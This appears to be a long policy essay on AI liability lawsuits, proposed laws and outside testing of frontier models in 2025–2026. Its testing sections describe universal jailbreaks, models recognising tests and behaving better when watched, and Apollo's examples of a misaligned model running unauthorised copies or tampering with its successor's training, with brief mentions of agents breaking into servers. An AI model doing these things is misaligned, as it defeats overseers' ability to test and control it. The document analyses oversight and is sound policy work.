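Suppose a hospital's AI system sent home a patient who was having a heart attack, and the developer had broken the AI Act's rules on training data. The patient would have had to prove the breach, show that it probably affected the system's decision, and show that the delay in treatment injured her. She would not have had to trace the error through the model. The developer could then have tried to disprove the link between the breach and the decision.

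Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presumed a breach if a company refused. For other systems, including most chatbots, courts would have presumed causation only if they found it excessively difficult to prove.

Industry associations objected that the new product law and national courts already covered most injuries, and that adding more rules before anyone had experience with the AI Act would create legal uncertainty. The first objection was fair for physical injuries, where the two directives overlapped. It was weaker for other harms, because product liability doesn't help people when a biased system wrongly rejects them for a job.

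The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement". CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, welcomed the decision. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, said only the big technology companies would benefit.

### Software becomes a product

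The revised Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law that didn't clearly cover software. Victims have to prove that a product was defective and the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data.

The directive also gives victims some of the help with proof that the abandoned proposal had offered. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both once the victim shows that they are likely. A criminal's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what a company owes.

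Developers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though national governments may remove this defence. A developer whose model behaves unexpectedly would probably try it, but would have to show that the defect was undiscoverable, which is much harder than showing that its own tests had missed it.

The directive leaves several gaps for AI. Under one of its recitals, information is not a product, so a court may have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous advice is a defect in the software or just information. Only individuals can claim compensation, so Hugging Face could not have used the directive after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. A developer is not liable if it shows that it never put the product on the market or into service. Someone injured by an unreleased model that escaped from a test might therefore receive no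 compensation under the directive.

That last gap helped revive the debate in the autumn of 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that several members of the European Parliament, including Voss and Brando Benifei, were concerned that gaps in the law left the public and European businesses without full protection when AI companies' experiments went wrong. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, maintained at a summit in Dublin that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. Even if she is right about prevention, the Act gives injured people no right to compensation.

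### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. Her lawyers describe the case as the first US wrongful-death suit against an AI company. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

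Character Technologies compared the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games. In a motion quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), it argued that the First Amendment "bars such attempted regulation via tort law". It also said that its app was a service rather than a product, and that Garcia had not identified a legal duty the company owed.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. At that stage, she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide only whether they could support a claim. She made three rulings that matter for other developers.

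First, she treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the characters' replies. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", so the company could raise the argument again.

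She also allowed claims against Google, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of a defective product. Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model and helped integrate its technology into the app.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who thinks the ruling endangers the whole AI industry, calls the line between design and expression illusory. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it says to users. That is true of a claim that the characters were too affectionate, but less true of age checks, which a company can add without changing the app's replies. Goldman thought the First Amendment prohibited compulsory age checks online, but the US Supreme Court upheld them for pornography sites in June 2025.

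His worry about Google matters more for frontier developers. He thinks the ruling suggests that any company that supplies a model for someone else's product could be strictly liable for the result, which might discourage developers from letting start-ups build on their models. But Garcia alleged that Google had also taken a substantial part in integrating the model into the product. A developer that only sold access to a sound model would have a better defence. If the model itself was defective, selling it through another company might not protect the developer.

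The parties settled in January 2026 without disclosing the terms. No appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling, and other judges don't have to follow it.

### Raine and the other ChatGPT cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco state court on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged the suicidal thoughts of their 16-year-old son, Adam, and discouraged him from confiding in them. Their claims include wrongful death, negligence, and strict liability for a defective design and missing warnings. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm.

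In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT. It said its terms barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent, and that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The argument about terms is fairly weak, since companies usually have to allow for foreseeable misuse and OpenAI knew that teenagers used its product. Causation is a more serious problem for the family. OpenAI says Adam had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and a jury would have to decide how much the conversations contributed.

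OpenAI has also described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", according to the National Law Review. If a judge accepted that description, it would probably decide only the product claims, although the Review says it would be decisive. In October 2023 a Los Angeles judge ruled that social media platforms weren't products but still let young users sue the companies for negligence. The Raines could likewise lose on strict liability and continue with their other claims.

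OpenAI may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. The law is a poor fit because ChatGPT writes its own replies.

An order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combined 12 suits, including the Raines', for joint management in February and paused them until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported the plan, but the Raines, who had sued months before the other plaintiffs, opposed it.

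In their petition, plaintiffs in seven of the other suits blame ChatGPT's long-term memory, human-like manner and tendency to agree with users. They also allege that OpenAI released it "without reasonable safety testing". If that claim goes to trial, jurors will decide how much testing a careful developer does before release, a question legislatures have mostly left to the companies.

Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that the group had grown to about two dozen cases by July and that lawyers expected at least 50. The judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August. In December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* described the families as still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. One plaintiff is a father in Lebanon whose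 15-year-old son died.

A separate but related federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it while the state cases continued (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). His ruling dealt with scheduling and overlap between the cases and did not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

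### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. Seven families and victims sued OpenAI in a San Francisco federal court in April. According to Michigan Public (2026), they accused the company of negligence and of supplying a defective product that did not challenge the shooter or direct her to real-world help. Thirty more plaintiffs sued in September, and the province sued after them.

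Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI saw the danger about eight months before the shooting. The plaintiffs say an automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", and a safety team recommended telling the police. In June 2025, the company's leaders allegedly overruled the team and closed the account instead, after which she opened another.

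OpenAI admits that it banned the account, and Altman has apologised for not alerting the police. But the company disputes parts of the story. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, had been involved in the original decision.

In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia. It said that most of the witnesses and records were there, and that the case raised questions about the province's police, schools, mental-health care and gun laws. It also claimed that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The location of the evidence is a good reason to move a case, but the argument about the province's interest is weaker now that the province has chosen to sue in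 California.

The latest ruling came on 3 December, when Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of OpenAI's request to seal the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). She ordered their release on 8 December, except for material on weapons and explosives. She called ChatGPT's responses to a user who had identified herself as a struggling minor "a central issue", but did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

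In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI denied that it could have known the gunman's plans and said it had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

American law generally doesn't require people to prevent a stranger's crime unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. California's Supreme Court recognised one such relationship in 1976, ruling that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. A chatbot company has a much looser relationship with its users, and a duty to warn could lead it to report many people who had only written violent fiction. It might also give the company a reason to stop reviewing conversations, to avoid learning of threats it would have to act on.

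The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI's own staff had allegedly already identified the user as dangerous, which makes their case stronger than one in which nobody noticed. They also allege that ChatGPT helped plan the attack, so their case doesn't rely only on OpenAI's failure to warn. A court could reject a general duty to warn and still let a jury decide whether the product was defective.

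### What the lawsuits leave open

Liability law has dealt much more with harm to individual users than with the disasters that frontier AI statutes address. Even the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because the definition doesn't cover a model helping someone plan a gun attack. No court has ruled on a developer's liability for harm on the scale the statute describes.

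The current cases could still set useful precedents. If a model helped a criminal release a pathogen, the victims would face the same questions about duty and causation as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. A ruling that a model is a product, or that its developer is responsible for another company's app, would matter in both kinds of case.

Other parts of the suicide cases would be much less relevant to a case about a pathogen. Those plaintiffs object to features that keep a lonely user talking, while a pathogen case would concern dangerous knowledge and weak safeguards. They also have logs from a closed service, which victims of an attack that used a downloaded model might lack.

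### Four proposals for new law

Legislators have proposed very different answers.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main limit or condition | Effect on a suit like the Raines' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate, September 2025 | Create a federal right to sue AI developers under product liability law | Victims must still prove a defect, a missing warning or a broken promise, and that it caused the harm | Would settle that ChatGPT is a product |
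| RISE Act, US Senate, June 2025 | Protect developers from suits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools | Developer must publish technical documents and explain the tool's limits; no protection for recklessness or fraud | None, because no professional was involved |
| SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 | Protect frontier developers from suits over mass-casualty or billion-dollar harm | Developer must publish safety documents, follow its protocol and not be reckless | None, because the harm is below the threshold |
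| Florida attorney general's proposal, September 2026 | Add criminal sanctions and a power to suspend AI companies | State officials, not victims, would enforce it | Separate from the family's claim |

The AI LEAD Act, from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would help plaintiffs most by ending the argument over whether AI is a product or a service. States could keep stronger protections. Developers could still raise a free-speech defence, because Congress can't override the First Amendment. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that developers think restricting what chatbots do would be unconstitutional.

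Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act on the theory that a trained professional can check an AI tool's work. If a doctor relied on a tool that missed a dangerous drug interaction, the patient could still sue the doctor, but the developer would be immune as long as it had published the required documents and explained the tool's weaknesses. This makes sense when the doctor could have spotted the mistake, but less sense as the tools become better than the people checking them. The patient might then be unable to recover damages from either one, because the doctor had acted reasonably and the developer was immune even if it had been careless.

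SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability in the cases with the most victims. For example, a developer might have published a weak safety protocol, followed it and released a model that helped someone kill 500 people. If the developer had been careless but not reckless, the victims' families could not have collected damages from it. OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic backed a stricter rival, but in July Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 instead.

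The liability protection in SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have mattered only in a future catastrophe. The bill would not have stopped the Raines or the Tumbler Ridge families from suing, so the lawsuits OpenAI already faced can't explain its support. Supporters could argue that without the bill, a single careless mistake might destroy a company that had published its methods and kept its promises. But unlike the American system for vaccines, the bill offered victims no compensation fund in exchange.

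Florida has gone in the opposite direction. Rinkerman (2026) describes the state attorney general's criminal investigation of OpenAI and the first lawsuit by a state against the company and Altman. In September the attorney general proposed criminal sanctions, including a power to suspend an AI company from operating in Florida. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that OpenAI was praising other states' bills at the time but had said nothing about Florida's proposal.

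Unlike damages, criminal penalties can deter executives who expect an insurer or a bankruptcy court to absorb the cost of a disaster. But they are poorly suited to careless releases, because prosecutors need proof beyond reasonable doubt and serious crimes usually require more than ordinary negligence. Suspending a company would also take its models away from every user in the state, including hospitals and businesses that had done nothing wrong.

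### Prevention and immunity

OpenAI has complained that state laws rely on liability after harm instead of preventing it, and it wants common tests, incident reports and checks before release. In September, OpenAI's Lehane endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, the first time the company had supported such a federal requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

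The complaint is a good one for catastrophes, but it less accurately describes the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which mostly concern what developers must do before anyone is hurt.

Courts can sometimes act early too. In April, a woman told a San Francisco court that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it to plan threats. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). She knew who was threatening her, but people who might die in an engineered epidemic have no such warning and nobody in particular to take to court.

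Anthropic also wants prevention, but it would keep liability. Its June 2026 proposal argued that compliance with federal rules should not bring "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. Nor could Congress use those rules to displace state statutes or ordinary tort claims outside the specific functions that federal law takes over. A developer could show a jury that it had passed every test, but the jury could decide that passing wasn't enough.

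Anthropic's position is better suited to the present, when companies still write most of the standards. The best argument for the national rules OpenAI prefers is that verdicts may differ from state to state. That is a reason to make the rules uniform, but not to let a careless developer owe nothing, as SB 3444 would have allowed. OpenAI could have the audits and release checks it wants without that protection.

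## Voluntary testing and outside evaluators, 2023–2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both want outsiders to check frontier models, but no American law in force requires it. Since 2023, outside testers have worked mostly at the developers' invitation. The developers have decided how much time the testers get, what they see and, in many cases, what they may publish.

### What a pre-release test consists of

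Testers usually begin with questions. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they ask it about practical laboratory problems and compare its answers with those of specialists. Question sets are quick and cheap, but a model that answers correctly may still be unable to finish a long project, so testers also set tasks. To measure hacking ability, for example, they have a model attack a simulated company network and count how many steps of the attack it completes.

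Outside evaluators also try to get past a model's safeguards. They disguise a forbidden request or invent a harmless reason for it, and record how long it takes to get an answer the model should have withheld. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on almost any dangerous question, because a criminal who learned it would need no other skill to bypass the safeguards.

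Neither method shows whether real people would do more harm with the model. To find that out, researchers compare people who use the model with people who have only the internet. Anthropic ran a small trial like this before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, asking participants to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for weapons.

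That summer a research group called Active Site ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Only 5.2 percent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two trials' results are compatible, since writing a plan is easier than keeping cells alive in a dish, but a developer could cite one and a regulator the other. Laboratory trials are also too slow to guide a release. By the time Active Site published its results in February 2026, the leading companies had replaced the models it tested.

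### Agreements with the British and American institutes

Seven companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would have their models tested internally and externally before release. That November, at the Bletchley Park summit in England, several developers agreed to let governments test their models too, and Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute. The promises were vague, and Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-release access.

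In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed more definite agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. The institute would get access to their major new models before and after release, but no power to stop a release. In the first joint test, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American testers got past the safeguards in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public. They reported this in November, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model.

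The agreements stayed in place after the change of administration, and CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but only after they are public, as it did with DeepSeek's models in September 2025.

Some of the tests have been useful. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

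Evaluators' access has been less reliable close to a release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers of o3 less than a week, compared with months for GPT-4. A year later, the British institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

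The testers found a real weakness and OpenAI responded, so both sides had reason to be satisfied with that exchange up to the last step. But because the agreement was voluntary, OpenAI did not have to wait for a working copy to be checked.

### Results depend on effort

A test may understate what a model can do. METR tested o3 for a relatively short time with simple tools, and warned that more thorough testing might have drawn better performance from it.

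In March 2026 researchers at the British institute measured how a model's token budget affects its ability to carry out a cyberattack. They gave models a simulated corporate network that required 32 steps to take over. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a ceiling. The larger budget required more money but no extra skill from the attacker. A tester who stops at 10 million tokens may therefore underestimate what a determined criminal could do with the model.

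Tests of safeguards have the same weakness. The institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological questions in the first and more than seven hours in the second. The safeguards had improved, but a tester who stopped after five hours on the second model would have reported that they held.

Extra effort in testing doesn't always produce a clear number. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, another version that OpenAI called "railfree", and the model's raw chains of thought. METR (2026) began its usual set of software tasks but found that the measurement depended heavily on how it chose to process the results. A confidentiality agreement also required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve METR's post explaining this.

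### Models can recognise tests

If a model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave with real users. In 2025, Needham and colleagues studied whether models can tell the difference, using 1,000 conversations from 61 sources, some from tests and others from real use. Given one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would be expected to rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

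That September, Anthropic found that in about 13 percent of one set of automated tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests, so some of its good behaviour had apparently depended on the suspicion.

OpenAI's partial remedy is to make tests more like ordinary use. According to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), the company replays past conversations, with private details protected, and has the new model write the replies. OpenAI says this improved its forecasts of misbehaviour after release and made models less likely to recognise a test. The method is limited because earlier users could not have asked for things that only the new model can do. It also favours developers, since outside testers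 don't have millions of past conversations to replay.

### Harm before release

The third weakness is timing. In July 2026 OpenAI let some of its staff use a model built for very long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that while staff were using it, the model failed in new ways that the company's pre-release tests had missed, so the company paused access and wrote new tests.

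Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argued in September that no examination of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples of what a misaligned model might do inside a company: run copies of itself without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. Whether the model succeeds depends partly on the company's precautions, such as whether it monitors every place the model runs. A tester who receives only the model can't examine those precautions.

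### Opposite conclusions from the same limits

Industry groups have argued that testing is too immature to require. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations told legislators that the "ecosystem" of AI auditors was virtually non-existent. They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex work. They wanted certified auditors who owed a duty of confidentiality and could face legal consequences for negligence.

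The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw the same complaint as a reason to legislate. In a July 2026 analysis, they concluded that the main obstacle to independent oversight was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards. A legislature can set those rules, whereas the profession may take a long time to mature on its own because few people will train for audits that nobody has to buy.

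In March 2024, Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought it "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a qualified third party to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wanted this because, he said, risks that had once been abstract were now "clearly here". The tests were still far from reliable, but he had come to think that waiting would be worse.

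The evidence supports using tests to justify adding safeguards or holding a model back more than it supports using them to declare a model safe. If a model helps a tester plan an attack, that is definite evidence of danger, and stronger tests would not overturn it. If the model does not help, the tester may have used too few resources, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. A developer that wants a passed test to protect it in court is therefore relying on the weaker kind of evidence.

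### METR inside Anthropic

Evaluators have responded to these limits by asking to work inside the companies. METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, reading unredacted drafts and asking for further evidence. In one review, METR found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, and published both its original and updated reviews so that readers could see what had changed.

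In February and March METR also ran a month-long pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, none of the companies removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had "employee-like access", and compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks.

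The first results came out on 5 November. METR's staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

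METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the risk METR was studying. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers at least know where they are relying on its word.

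METR also used its access to disagree with Anthropic. In a companion review of the company's August risk report, METR accepted that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. An outsider with only the public report would have struggled to make that argument.

### OpenAI's narrower pilot

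Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements.

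| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Main access | Internal data, tools and interviews | Training, testing and internal use, within a set scope | OpenAI's alignment tests, on site |
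| Openness about limits | May disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether they affected its findings | May publish the conditions and limits of its work | Announced its working conditions before it began |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to speak to OpenAI's employees. Apollo's staff may hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI first. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

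The rule about employees is the most damaging restriction. An evaluator needs to meet employees who are worried about a model, but they are unlikely to speak freely once OpenAI has been told about the conversation. A company has fair reasons to keep strangers out of its messages, which contain personal matters and product plans, but much less reason to know which of its staff want to discuss safety.

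Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for its choice of organisations and for acting voluntarily, but judged that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise. That seems right, though the pilot is still an improvement on June, when OpenAI's press and legal staff had to approve METR's findings before publication.

### Who should evaluate, and who should pay

Developers can test a model every day of its training and know it better than anyone, but they lose money if the result is bad. Government testers have no commercial interest in the result and can use classified knowledge about weapons. They could also read the evidence that Anthropic withheld from METR's readers while keeping it confidential. However, they have trouble matching the companies' salaries, and ministers can change the testers' priorities. Private evaluators can specialise and publish,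 but they have difficulty with funding. The FRONTIER Act would license such bodies to examine the largest developers.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, only free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. Forgoing payment protects its judgment, but philanthropy may not be able to pay for close examination of every frontier developer. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it. Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic named alongside METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, is an awkward choice by that standard because it also has a large business helping clients use Anthropic's models.

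If the developer pays the evaluator, banning fees that depend on the result isn't enough to keep the evaluator impartial, because one that fails a client may not be hired next year. California's Senate Judiciary Committee warned in April 2025 that competing private certifiers would have a reason to lower their standards, and called this a "race to the bottom".

Economists have tested a remedy for a similar problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment that instead assigned some factories an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit,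 and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The same system could work for AI. Developers would pay into a fund and a public body would assign the evaluator, much as Anthropic's June proposal for pooled funding would allow. The main obstacle is that few organisations can examine a frontier model well, so random assignment might pick a weak evaluator. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has also argued that access is of limited use without expertise and repeatable tests. Repeating tests would be harder than in Gujarat, where inspectors could measure the same chimney again. Still, a public body could rotate among a handful of qualified evaluators and let a developer object to one that worked for a competitor.

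### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI evaluators and auditors on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires companies to hire one. SB 813 creates a process for the state to recognise expert evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors.

SB 813 originally offered protection in court in exchange for testing. In the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the developer and anyone using the model would have had a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional. In its April 2025 analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but sends its cars out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the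 system's developer.

The bill gave the attorney general little control over the certifiers. The office could approve a certifier's plan but not change it, and each certifier would audit its own independence. Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, told the committee that it was one of probably only a handful of organisations qualified to do the work.

Supporters reasonably argued that government can't rewrite technical rules as fast as AI changes, so specialists should write them and developers should get some benefit for complying. The Consumer Attorneys of California answered that companies could already show a jury that they had followed good standards, and that victims shouldn't lose their rights because of poor ones.

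By July 2026 little of the protection was left.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would set the terms | Effect of certification or an audit in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private bodies approved by the attorney general | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The same bodies, under rules from the attorney general | Presumption that the developer took due care, which contrary evidence could overcome |
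| July 2026 | A seven-member state commission | An audit is relevant but doesn't decide the case |
| Signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency, advised by working groups | An audit is relevant but doesn't decide the case |

The commission was dropped after the Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough to write standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The agency now has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for evaluators. Evaluators may charge market rates but cannot accept a fee that depends on the result, and the client must not control them.

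The signed text, reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant in a lawsuit, with no mention of whether the developer passed. A developer could therefore tell a jury that it had been audited, though the victim's lawyers would presumably ask what the auditor had found. This is sensible for the courts, but it gives a careful company only a modest legal benefit for hiring an evaluator and a careless company no reason to hire one.

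AB 1405 deals with the auditors' conduct. The June 2026 version, as summarised by CalMatters, barred auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, and from taking work where they had a financial interest that could impair their objectivity. It protected whistleblowers inside audit firms. An auditor that broke the rules could lose its place on the registry and be referred to the attorney general. An earlier version would have cost the state between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

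California has rules for AI auditors, but as of July 2026 it had never enacted a requirement for independent AI audits. Legislators removed audit requirements from SB 53 and from a 2025 law on companion chatbots before passing them. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If she is right, the two laws on auditors will already have addressed the trade associations' complaint that nobody had decided who was qualified to audit.

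### China's compulsory test

Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. A company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. It then files the results with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which can run its own tests before registering the service. Hundreds of services have been through the process.

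A technical standard published in 2024, which has since become a national standard, sets the requirements for passing. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including threats to state power and national unity, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and violations of privacy. It must draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

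The company also needs two smaller sets of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model ought to refuse, and the other contains questions it ought to answer, including some on Chinese history, culture and the political system. From a sample of at least 300 in each set, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first and no more than 5 percent of the second:

0.95 × 300 = 285 refusals, at least

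0.05 × 300 = 15 refusals, at most

The second limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything, a problem that Western safety tests can also have.

These rules are much clearer than anything in the American or European frameworks. A start-up can work out in advance whether it will pass, and an official can repeat the test. But the pass rates are best suited to the Chinese government's main worry, unacceptable content reaching a large audience. The regulator can demand corrections later if 100 of 1,000 answers are politically embarrassing, but a model passes easily even if one answer in 1,000 is a working method for making a nerve agent, and that damage could be irreversible.

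Answers to a fixed question bank are also weak evidence of what an agent would do over several days with access to a computer. The assessment applies to services for the public, so it leaves out models that a company uses only internally, including any that escape before the company has a service to register.

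## Who may stop a release, June to December 2026

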